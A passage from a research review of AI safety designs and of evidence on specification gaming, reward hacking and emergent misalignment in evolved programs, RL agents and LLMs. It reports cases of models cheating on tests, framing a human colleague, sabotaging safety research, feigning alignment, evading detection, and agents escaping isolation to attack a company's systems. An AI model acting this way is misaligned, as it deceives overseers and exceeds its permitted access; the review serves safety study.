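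The proposal assumes that people will keep each service's job small and won't join services into something with open-ended aims. Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and thinks the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides, he called his ideas "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so they are partly a forecast. Four years later, he thought the abstract model fitted events quite well, although LLMs had turned out very differently from what he had expected. The fit looks worse in 2026, because one LLM can translate, write code and plan, so much of the generality is inside a single system rather than spread across services.

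### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio, a Turing Award winner, proposes building AI for which step 2, the premise about goals, would be false. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system could cause a loss of control only if it had intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. The paper's proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities.

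One part of it, the world-model, proposes theories that explain the data. The other, the inference machine, answers a question by averaging over those theories. In symbols, the probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, is

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T)$$

where each T is a theory. There are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and if it is short. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions to pursue some goal would divide it by 1,024. That isn't a huge penalty. Cohen and colleagues' worry about imitators was that RL could amplify an unlikely behaviour of this kind, but Scientist AI has no reward that would do so.

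The system also has to separate what people write from what is true. An LLM that reads "this medicine is harmless" learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI could learn about liars without learning to lie, because it would record which company made the claim, then estimate whether the medicine is harmless and why the company said so.

Even a pure predictor could influence the world. If it predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. If it predicts that the bank is sound, that may also come true. A predictor free to choose between the two would have some power over the outcome. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the later version of the design, separate code that people can inspect chooses between self-fulfilling predictions.

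That version comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, who try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their main requirement is that training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Their bound then has a simple form:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

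They group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply any group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most R times C, or one in a million.

Those two numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and that C is small because training contains no signal about consequences. The case for a small R is another counting argument, so Belrose and Pope's reply to Carlsmith, that a count means little without an account of what training selects, also applies. The argument about C is meant to provide that account, but Bengio and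 colleagues give reasons for assuming C is small rather than a proof.

The bound also doesn't cover misuse of the predictor, honest mistakes, agents built on top of it, or interactions between several predictors. A predictor counts as safe if its predictions match what the data support, even if the data don't reveal some danger.

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives requirements for turning text into claims and facts but no finished algorithm. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025, proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio is now convinced people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

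### When the estimate is wrong

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. The guardrail targets step 5, loss of control, without changing those systems' goals.

Suppose an agent that runs a hospital's computers wants to restart a database at noon. The guardrail must block any action with more than a 0.1% chance of harming a patient. It gives a weight of 98% to the theory that a backup will take over smoothly, which would make the chance of harm 0.01%. It gives 2% to the theory that the backup is out of date, which would make it 20%. The average is

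$$0.98\times0.0001+0.02\times0.2\approx0.0041$$

or about 0.41%, so the guardrail blocks the restart. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would have put the risk at 0.01% and allowed it. This is why Bengio and colleagues insist on averaging.

Now suppose the guardrail's estimates are ten times too low. It puts the restart's risk at 0.041% and allows it, although the real risk is four times the permitted level. The guardrail will now allow any action with a real risk of up to 1%. That may be tolerable once, but agents act often. The table assumes that the actions are independent and that each has the highest risk the guardrail would allow.

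| Number of actions | Chance of at least one harm if the estimates are right | If they are ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Even with perfect estimates, a limit of 0.1% is much too loose for a busy agent. The hospital could lower the limit to 0.01%, so that even if the estimates were ten times too low, the real limit would be 0.1%. But if the estimates were accurate or ten times too high, the guardrail would block many useful actions, and the staff would soon want to relax it.

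A guardrail's errors can be worse when an agent selects for them than when they are random. An agent that tries a thousand plans and submits whichever one passes will tend to find plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates, even if it isn't trying to deceive anybody. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said the same when he launched LawZero, and hoped that a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the largest scale.

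A fixed limit also ignores the risk of doing nothing. An operation with a 2% risk of death would fail the hospital's test even if the patient had a 10% chance of dying without it. The 2026 design instead blocks an answer or action when

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{act}}}{1-p_{\text{act}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{wait}}}{1-p_{\text{wait}}}>\alpha$$

Here the two probabilities are the chances of harm from acting and from holding back, and α is the limit. The operation passes because acting is safer than waiting. The errors cancel if the guardrail underestimates both odds by a factor of ten, but if it underestimates only the odds of harm from acting, the left side is too low by the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, which could easily let a dangerous action through.

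### Proof before action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, calls for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world-model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

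An insulin pump, for example, might be controlled by a neural network that nobody understands. The world-model describes how blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification forbids dangerously low blood sugar. The verifier checks the doses that the network might give and shows that the chance of a violation is below one in a million. This removes step 5, because even a network with bad goals would have almost no chance of causing the forbidden harm. The approach therefore doesn't need to remove step 3, misalignment.

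But the guarantee holds only inside the model. In general,

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{harm}\mid\text{model right})+P(\text{model wrong})$$

If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, such as another drug the patient takes, the guarantee limits the risk only to about 1%, not to one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues want models to deliberately overestimate what could go wrong, where feasible. They require only enough detail for the specification and the setting.

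This seems achievable for a pump. It is much harder for a general agent that deals with people, because the model would have to predict how people behave and the specification would have to define harm to them. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. They would let the guardrail account for many plausible readings of a safety rule, which is more practical but gives less certainty.

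By 2026, researchers were trying to combine learning with verification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act and also build a simpler, symbolic version that software can check. It cites researchers who measured how much error such simplification introduces. The proposal addresses the right problem, since the guarantee is only as good as the model. But it is still a research plan with some early results, and no one could apply it to a general agent today.

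### A planner with guardrails

LeCun, who doubts that LLMs will reach human level, accepts that capable machines will have goals. He wants engineers to write those goals explicitly into the cost function that his planner minimizes. In slides from a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) splits the cost module, which computes "discomfort", into a fixed intrinsic cost and a critic that learns to predict future costs.

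LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, presents a design as a way to build machines that can learn, reason and plan yet are "steerable and safe". Its safety is meant to come from guardrail objectives added to the task. For example, a robot carrying coffee might choose between two routes by picking the one with the lower total penalty. The short route has a penalty of 1 for time, but the robot would knock over a child, for which the guardrail adds 1,000. The long route has a penalty of 3, so the robot takes it. The guardrail applies to every plan, whatever the user asks for, whereas an LLM's refusal is a learned habit that an unusual prompt may get around.

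If this works, it removes step 3, because the machine would pursue what its developers intended. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost module. He compares it to innate human drives, such as the one that makes pain unpleasant. He agrees that the design might lead to controllable and even kind machines, but only if somebody first solves this hard technical problem.

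The coffee robot shows why this is hard. Its guardrail has to recognise a child, which a camera doesn't measure directly. Engineers could train a network to recognise children or, more ambitiously, suffering, but a planner looking for a low cost might find situations that the network misclassifies. One reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would probably be computed from the world-model's internal variables rather than from raw camera images. This could help, since those variables may already represent people. But their meanings can also shift as the world-model learns, and a fixed guardrail would still rely on the old ones.

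LeCun's approach is reasonable for a household robot, because its engineers can list most of the hazards, watch it fail and then cover any hazards they missed. Byrnes is right that it gives little protection against a planner much better than its engineers at finding what they missed. Nobody has yet built a planner of this kind capable enough to settle the question.

### Would a safe design last?

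Safe designs would help little if people abandoned them for something more profitable. The debate goes back to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, argued that general AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does nothing to make anyone take it.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, predicts that agents will replace such tools for two reasons. The first is economic, since people would rather have a task done for them than get excellent advice on how to do it. The second is that human approval limits speed, so an owner gains more by removing the person as the AI gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process, and if the person accounts for a tenth, the limit is ten times.

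Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question. A medical trial that adapts to its early results, for example, can often use a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An agent can also work as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

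The forum post *Tools want to become agents* considers a user who asks a tool AI for the best plan to use everything they own. The tool is one of the most valuable things they own, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Drexler doesn't deny that people will want agents. A comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes the importance of concerns about agents and isn't debating it. He argues that people can use agents for one task at a time. A company can have an agent drive a lorry or negotiate a purchase without giving any system a lasting aim, and he sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions. People can also supervise fast research without approving each step. But many people just want more money, and they would have a use for an agent with no fixed task and no end date.

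Bengio and colleagues can answer part of the argument about intelligence. A Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and people could then run the best ones. The AI would get much of the benefit of choosing its own data without taking any action itself, though Gwern's point that humans are slow would still apply.

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well since 2024. LLMs began as predictors of text, which is about as close to a pure tool as AI gets, and companies have turned them into agents that write software and use computers. According to Infobae, Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are betting on autonomous agents because of the immediate profits. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that users want agents too. Even LawZero is now working on agentic extensions of its predictor.

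Gwern's argument about intelligence is harder to judge. LLMs got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without selecting any of it, and some researchers think large predictors will continue to provide most of the intelligence in agents. RL has since made LLMs better at reasoning, which supports Gwern's argument but doesn't show that a non-agent must be much less intelligent.

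Drexler was partly right as well, since people mostly give these agents one job at a time. But limiting an agent's job doesn't guarantee limits on how it does that job. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. To prevent this, a service would need firm limits on its actions as well as its purpose.

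Companies are probably more likely to adopt a guardrail than a replacement for agents, because a guardrail could let them use agents they would otherwise consider too dangerous. But if the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent, checking every action might cost about as much as running the agent, and a competitor can save that money by switching the guardrail off.

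## Whether the same failures appear under different ways of training

Bengio and Byrnes think the danger comes largely from training on reward. Yudkowsky and Soares trace it to gradient descent, and Omohundro expected it in any design that pursues a goal. If one of these is the cause, the failures should disappear when researchers train a system without it.

### Passing the test without doing the job

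Specification gaming can occur without gradient descent or a machine that has goals. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary search. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims first tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk by scoring each one on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, and some of them also somersaulted. He stopped this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

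GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, after which every candidate got a perfect score.

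Evolution can produce something that looks like scheming. Ofria, one of the contributors, bred programs that copied themselves and tried to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying until the test was over. The programs had no hidden plan, so a system that behaves well only when people test it isn't necessarily scheming, though it may be just as hard to catch.

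Researchers still use evolutionary search, now with much more capable programs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks parents from it for the next round. The agents can't modify this process, though the developers mention letting them do so as a possible next step. Protecting all of the scoring in the same way would have prevented the trick with the deleted file, but not the one with the empty list.

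In *Specification gaming*, the DeepMind researchers Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) list about 60 similar cases, many of them from RL. The cases include the Lego brick, the boat race and an agent that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The agent's reward came from people who judged its attempts on camera, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to grasp the object. Krakovna and colleagues blame how designers specify the task, not the RL algorithm. A better algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss.

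LLMs trained with RL also find such loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from four developers tasks with shortcuts. In one task, the model had to pick out certain entries from a large log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 looked through the folder, found a file of precomputed answers that its instructions never mentioned, and copied them in two steps. The answers were correct, so the run passed.

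Thaman left that file there on purpose, but real training tasks have many accidental loopholes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during a single RL run. One public collection let the model look up the correct repair in a project's history. Another included problems with blank instructions.

Pure imitation is a partial exception, since a model trained only to imitate mostly learns just the cheats in its examples. But Thaman cites work by Taylor and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on many minor cheats and found that the models went on to cheat in new settings.

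### The wrong goal from the right reward

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score has no loophole. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and made its way skilfully to the end.

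The more often Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place during training, the less often the agent missed it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for it wherever it was.

The learning algorithm may matter as well. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a method called ACE learned to go for the coin even though the coin was always at the end of its training levels. But this agent also kept learning in the new levels, without any reward, so it differed from the standard agent in both its algorithm and its experience. The comparison also comes from the people who proposed the method.

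There is a similar ambiguity when training rewards an LLM for cheating on coding tests. The model could learn a trick for passing tests, or it could become dishonest in general, and both would earn the same reward. (This isn't a pure case of goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was faulty to begin with.)

### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about several ways to cheat, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on invented articles and papers about them. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The researchers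 also tried inoculation prompting, which in this case meant adding a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Outsiders can't use Anthropic's models or training tasks, so a team at UK AISI rebuilt the experiment with public ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, on competition programming problems with three loopholes, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat in most set-ups, even though the prompt told them not to, and even with some penalties (β in the RL formula) for moving away from the original model. When the models knew about the loopholes only from invented documents, both Olmo models learned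 to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour was uneven. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's results over six tests, and the highest average among the models that knew the loopholes only from documents was 12.8%. One test puts the model in a trading firm that will expand its use of AI if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can invent the evidence, and the model with the highest average did so 65% of the time. Its six scores add up to about 77 percentage points, so this test contributed 65 of them. Framing a colleague in two thirds of attempts is alarming, but the model's average doesn't show that it had become bad in every way. In two of the four models, training on the invented documents had already raised the average before any RL, so learning to cheat wasn't the only cause of the misbehaviour.

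In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, told it about loopholes such as ending the program before any test could run, and rewarded it for passing. The model's average score on ten measures of misalignment rose in the runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others. With an inoculating prompt, the models that cheated scored about the same as those that did not.

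They then tried to inoculate the model before RL by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of cheating, and kept doing so when challenged, but after RL it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. The four runs with documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without had scores between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that those four runs would score highest is 1 in 126, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break.

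Other models have shown little or no spread. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat through RL and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, though the researchers saw some misaligned behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues, however, got harmful and deceptive answers on all sorts of subjects from a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code. So misalignment can spread without RL, and RL doesn't always make it spread. Published results may overstate how common this is, because people are less likely to write up an experiment in which nothing spread.

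The inoculation results are the best evidence about the cause. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the network and the reward stay the same, and the model cheats either way, but a short addition to the prompt determines whether the cheating spreads. An explanation based only on reward, or only on goal-seeking, wouldn't predict this. It fits the persona model well, because someone who cheats with permission isn't showing a bad character. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation, perhaps because there was less misalignment to prevent.

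If the persona explanation is right, the spread of cheating to other tasks depends on associations the model learned from human text. An agent that had never learned from such text might cheat only on tasks like the ones it trained on. But nobody could inoculate it with a sentence, and it would have no good character to fall back on.

### How much of this comes from reinforcement learning?

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, with the same network design and pre-training. V3's later training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to RL. V3 exploited shortcuts 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Each model did 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks. If each task in a chain is counted separately, that makes 180 tasks, so the percentages would correspond to 1 exploit for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero.

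The difference is large, but Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their later training. R1-Zero skipped the supervised fine-tuning that shows a model how a helpful assistant behaves, so its cheating could come from the RL it had or from the fine-tuning it lacked. RL doesn't make cheating inevitable, since Anthropic also uses it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%. But models with rates near zero cheated more on versions of the tasks where an honest solution was harder to reach. When Thaman closed off some of the shortcuts, exploits fell by 88% and the models completed just as many tasks.

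*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes closer to separating RL from the tasks it uses. The researchers took two models they had trained to have a certain character and gave both RL on tasks that rewarded cheating. They also tried standard RL on coding tasks not deliberately made easy to cheat on. The models then attempted problems with incorrect tests, which they could pass only by cheating.

| Basis of the model's character training | Cheating after standard coding RL | Cheating after RL that rewarded cheating |
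|---|---|---|
| Rules that the researchers assigned | 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules grounded in values | 6.4% | 13% |

After standard coding RL, both models cheated less than before on a second set of impossible problems. So RL mostly taught these models whatever the tasks rewarded, which is again Krakovna and colleagues' point about specification. Earlier training also matters, since the same reward for cheating had much less effect on the model in the second row.

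Cheating on a test is very different from the power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests for behaviour closer to their prediction. It examines whether LLMs trained directly by RL are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than LLMs trained on human feedback. Its test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another LLM judges whether each answer contains this kind of reasoning.

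Two finished models usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which stage of training caused a difference in their behavior. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 16 saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive points in its later training. The table gives five of them.

| Point in training | Scenarios with instrumental reasoning, out of 76 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
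|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Step 200 of RL on verifiable rewards | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| End of RL | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The first big rise in the rate came from training on preferred answers, before any RL on verifiable rewards. That RL raised the rate slightly, then lowered it to less than half of where it started. If rewarding success steadily taught models to seek power, the rate should have kept rising. The rate also fell overall for a larger model in the same family, which started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

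There are several reasons to treat this result cautiously. The peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, and a second LLM judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers there, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. RL often makes a model's chain of thought longer, so some of the later answers may have ended before they reached anything worth judging. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the RL may have narrowed the model's behaviour around the kinds of reasoning that earn reward, which is different from making it safe. They used RL on problems with checkable answers, where power doesn't help, so their result is little evidence about how an agent trained over months to run a business would behave.

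### Cheating under less controlled conditions

In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures reliable. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the rate.

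METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Byrnes makes the same argument about rewards that depend on visible behaviour, and Ofria's programs show that selection can produce the same avoidance without any planning. METR's post isn't fully independent evidence, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve it, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

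A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could not pass honestly. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and they recognised that this was outside the scope of their tasks. They were also trying to get round a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place. A much simpler cheat would have worked.

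The attack resembles the argument by Cohen and colleagues about an agent that intervenes in how it receives its reward. It also looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents sought information and access to help them get a score. But the score was for an assigned exercise, and nothing in METR's account shows that the agents wanted power for any larger purpose. Redwood Research, which had a researcher on the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Several OpenAI models were running the same kind of task, so some may have been much more inclined to join in than others, but we would need to know how many agents ran on each model to be sure.

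### An experiment that would separate the causes

Evolved programs, simulated robots and LLMs have all gamed their specifications, so that failure doesn't depend on transformers. The evidence about cheating that spreads and about instrumental reasoning comes from transformers first trained on human text. None of the experiments described here changes the type of network while keeping the text, reward and tasks the same.

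It is easier to change the learning method. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares RL with evolution strategies as ways to fine-tune an LLM. Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier use of evolution strategies on the Atari game Q*bert, where the method found a bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. With θ once more for the weights, each round changes them by

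$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The computer makes N copies of the model and adds a different small random change, εᵢ, to the weights of each. It scores every copy, and Zᵢ is how many standard deviations a copy's score is above or below the average. The model's weights then move towards the changes that scored well, by an amount that depends on α. No step requires a gradient. Researchers could train one copy of Llama this way and another by RL, both on Jose and Stastny's faulty tests. If both learned to cheat and became more generally misaligned, neither behaviour would depend on gradient descent.

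A fuller experiment would start with a transformer, a recurrent network and a diffusion model, all trained on the same text. Researchers would then train each network separately by RL and by evolution strategies, both on tasks with loopholes and on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. That makes 12 combinations, or 60 runs if each is repeated five times. Five is probably the minimum, because Jose and Stastny's runs varied a good deal even under identical conditions.

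The systems compared would need to be equally good at honest coding, even if some took more training to get there. Otherwise a weak network might look safe only because it couldn't find the loopholes. Each system would then take the same unrelated tests, with prompts that encourage misbehaviour and prompts that forbid it, as in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026). If the results varied much less between types of network than between sets of training tasks, developers could worry less about the type of network and more about the tasks.

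The most useful addition would be a group of agents trained only on reward, with no human text. Byrnes would expect them to be ruthless whenever it helped them, even in situations unlike their training. If cheating spreads only through personas, these agents should cheat only on tasks similar to those where they learned to. Many RL agents are trained without human text, but most can do only one thing, such as play a game. A fair test would need agents with enough other abilities that they could misuse some of them.

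## Whether safety methods carry over to another architecture

A safety method can work on only one AI design even when the risk it addresses is common to many. Researchers developed most of today's safety methods on LLMs, and it is unclear whether that work would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over is not an LLM.

Some researchers who work on LLMs have asked themselves this, and their answer is mostly no. They count as an LLM any system that developers first train by gradient descent on a great deal of data about the world, whether or not all of it is text, and then adjust through fine-tuning or RL. They consider five kinds of system that would break this pattern, starting with the closest to present LLMs:

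- An LLM that keeps learning after release and gets most of its ability from a growing memory, while its weights stay the same.
- A neurosymbolic hybrid that owes much of its ability to the symbolic part.
- A system that learns to pursue goals, perhaps through RL, before it has a broad model of the world.
- A group of agents far more capable than any of its members, as a human society is.
- A system that other AIs build in detail. To teach it law, for example, an LLM might edit its weights directly instead of giving it textbooks to learn from.

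They assume that developers can train the new system to do particular things, and that it is at least as capable as today's LLMs but not vastly more capable than people. Their argument therefore doesn't cover a superintelligence. Byrnes's brain-like AGI fits the third description best.

On this view, people could use many safety methods directly on the new system, including behavioural tests, much of the work on reading a network's internal numbers, and experiments in which researchers deliberately train a fault into a model to study it. Other work would help indirectly, because LLMs will probably help build whatever comes next, and well-aligned LLMs would make better helpers. A few methods, most clearly reading the chain of thought, depend on some peculiarity of LLMs and might be lost.

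### Tests of behaviour

A behavioural test puts a system in a situation and records what it does, so the tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside. The test that let a model frame a colleague at a trading firm would run unchanged on a recurrent network or a hybrid, as long as the system could read the prompt and respond. The same is true of programs that write and run such tests automatically.

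Experiments also carry over. Researchers could give a new kind of system a hidden goal and ask a second team to find it, or rerun the reward-hacking studies with the same faulty coding tasks. They would have to repeat the training, but they would already know which questions were worth asking, and LLMs could do much of the programming.

The same test result might mean something different on another system, though. Suppose that 30 out of 100 LLMs flatter their users, and that a written test flags 27 of them and only 7 of the other 70. A flagged LLM is then about 79% likely to be a flatterer. If the persona model is right, the test works because the written answers and the flattery come from the same character. A system that learned each skill from a separate reward may have no such character. If the test flags flatterers and non-flatterers equally often among such systems, a flagged system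 is no more likely to flatter than any other.

Developers could check whether a test still predicts behavior in a new architecture by comparing its scores with what the new systems do in use. This is practical for flattery, which is common and fairly easy to see, but not for a willingness to seize power, because nobody can wait for enough examples.

Results from studying deliberately trained faults may not carry over either. Even in an LLM, a fault that researchers train in may differ from one that arises by itself, and the difference could be larger or smaller in another design. A new system might also be better at recognising tests. Ofria's self-copying programs could recognise them without language or plans, so the problem isn't limited to LLMs. If the system keeps learning after release, even an accurate test result will go out of date.

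### Looking inside another network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. In 2024, two teams examined whether tools designed for transformers would work on newer recurrent networks. Both teams used Mamba, a state-space model (a recurrent network with a running summary of fixed size), and RWKV, a similar network. These networks performed about as well as transformers of equal size, so it seemed possible that they would replace transformers.

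In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools. One of them steers a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. To find the right numbers for a behaviour z, such as resisting changes to itself, the researchers used questions with two possible answers and calculated, for each layer ℓ,

$$v_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid \text{not } z]$$

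Here h stands for the activations at the point where the model answers, and v is the average h for answers that show the behaviour minus the average h for answers that don't. Adding v should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.

Steering had similar, limited effects in both kinds of network. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, it changed the probability of answers that showed a survival instinct by at most 0.15. In a transformer of similar size, it changed the probability of made-up facts by at most 0.2. It had little effect on flattery in either. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent networks through the running summary, which a transformer doesn't have. When they added the difference between "use French" and "write in English" to RWKV's summary and then asked for a story about dogs, it wrote the story in French.

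Another tool, the tuned lens, predicts a model's next word from the activations in its middle layers. The predictions improved from layer to layer in the recurrent networks, as they do in transformers.

The last experiment matters most for safety, because it tested whether the truth could be found inside models that gave false answers. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained the name Bob. They then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to find the correct answers to easy questions with Alice's name, and tested it on hard questions with Bob's. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best type of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the matching transformer. Its Mamba scores ranged from 0.98 on one task to about 0.5 on two others. A detector for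 telling Bob's questions from Alice's worked slightly less well on Mamba than on the transformer.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activations of a small Mamba model with those of Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They found almost no similarity between individual neurons, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 24,576. One feature might respond to full stops and another to a particular subject. For each Pythia feature, the researchers found the Mamba feature that correlated with it most closely over a million tokens.

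| Where the matching features came from | Average correlation with the Pythia features |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with a newly trained autoencoder | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

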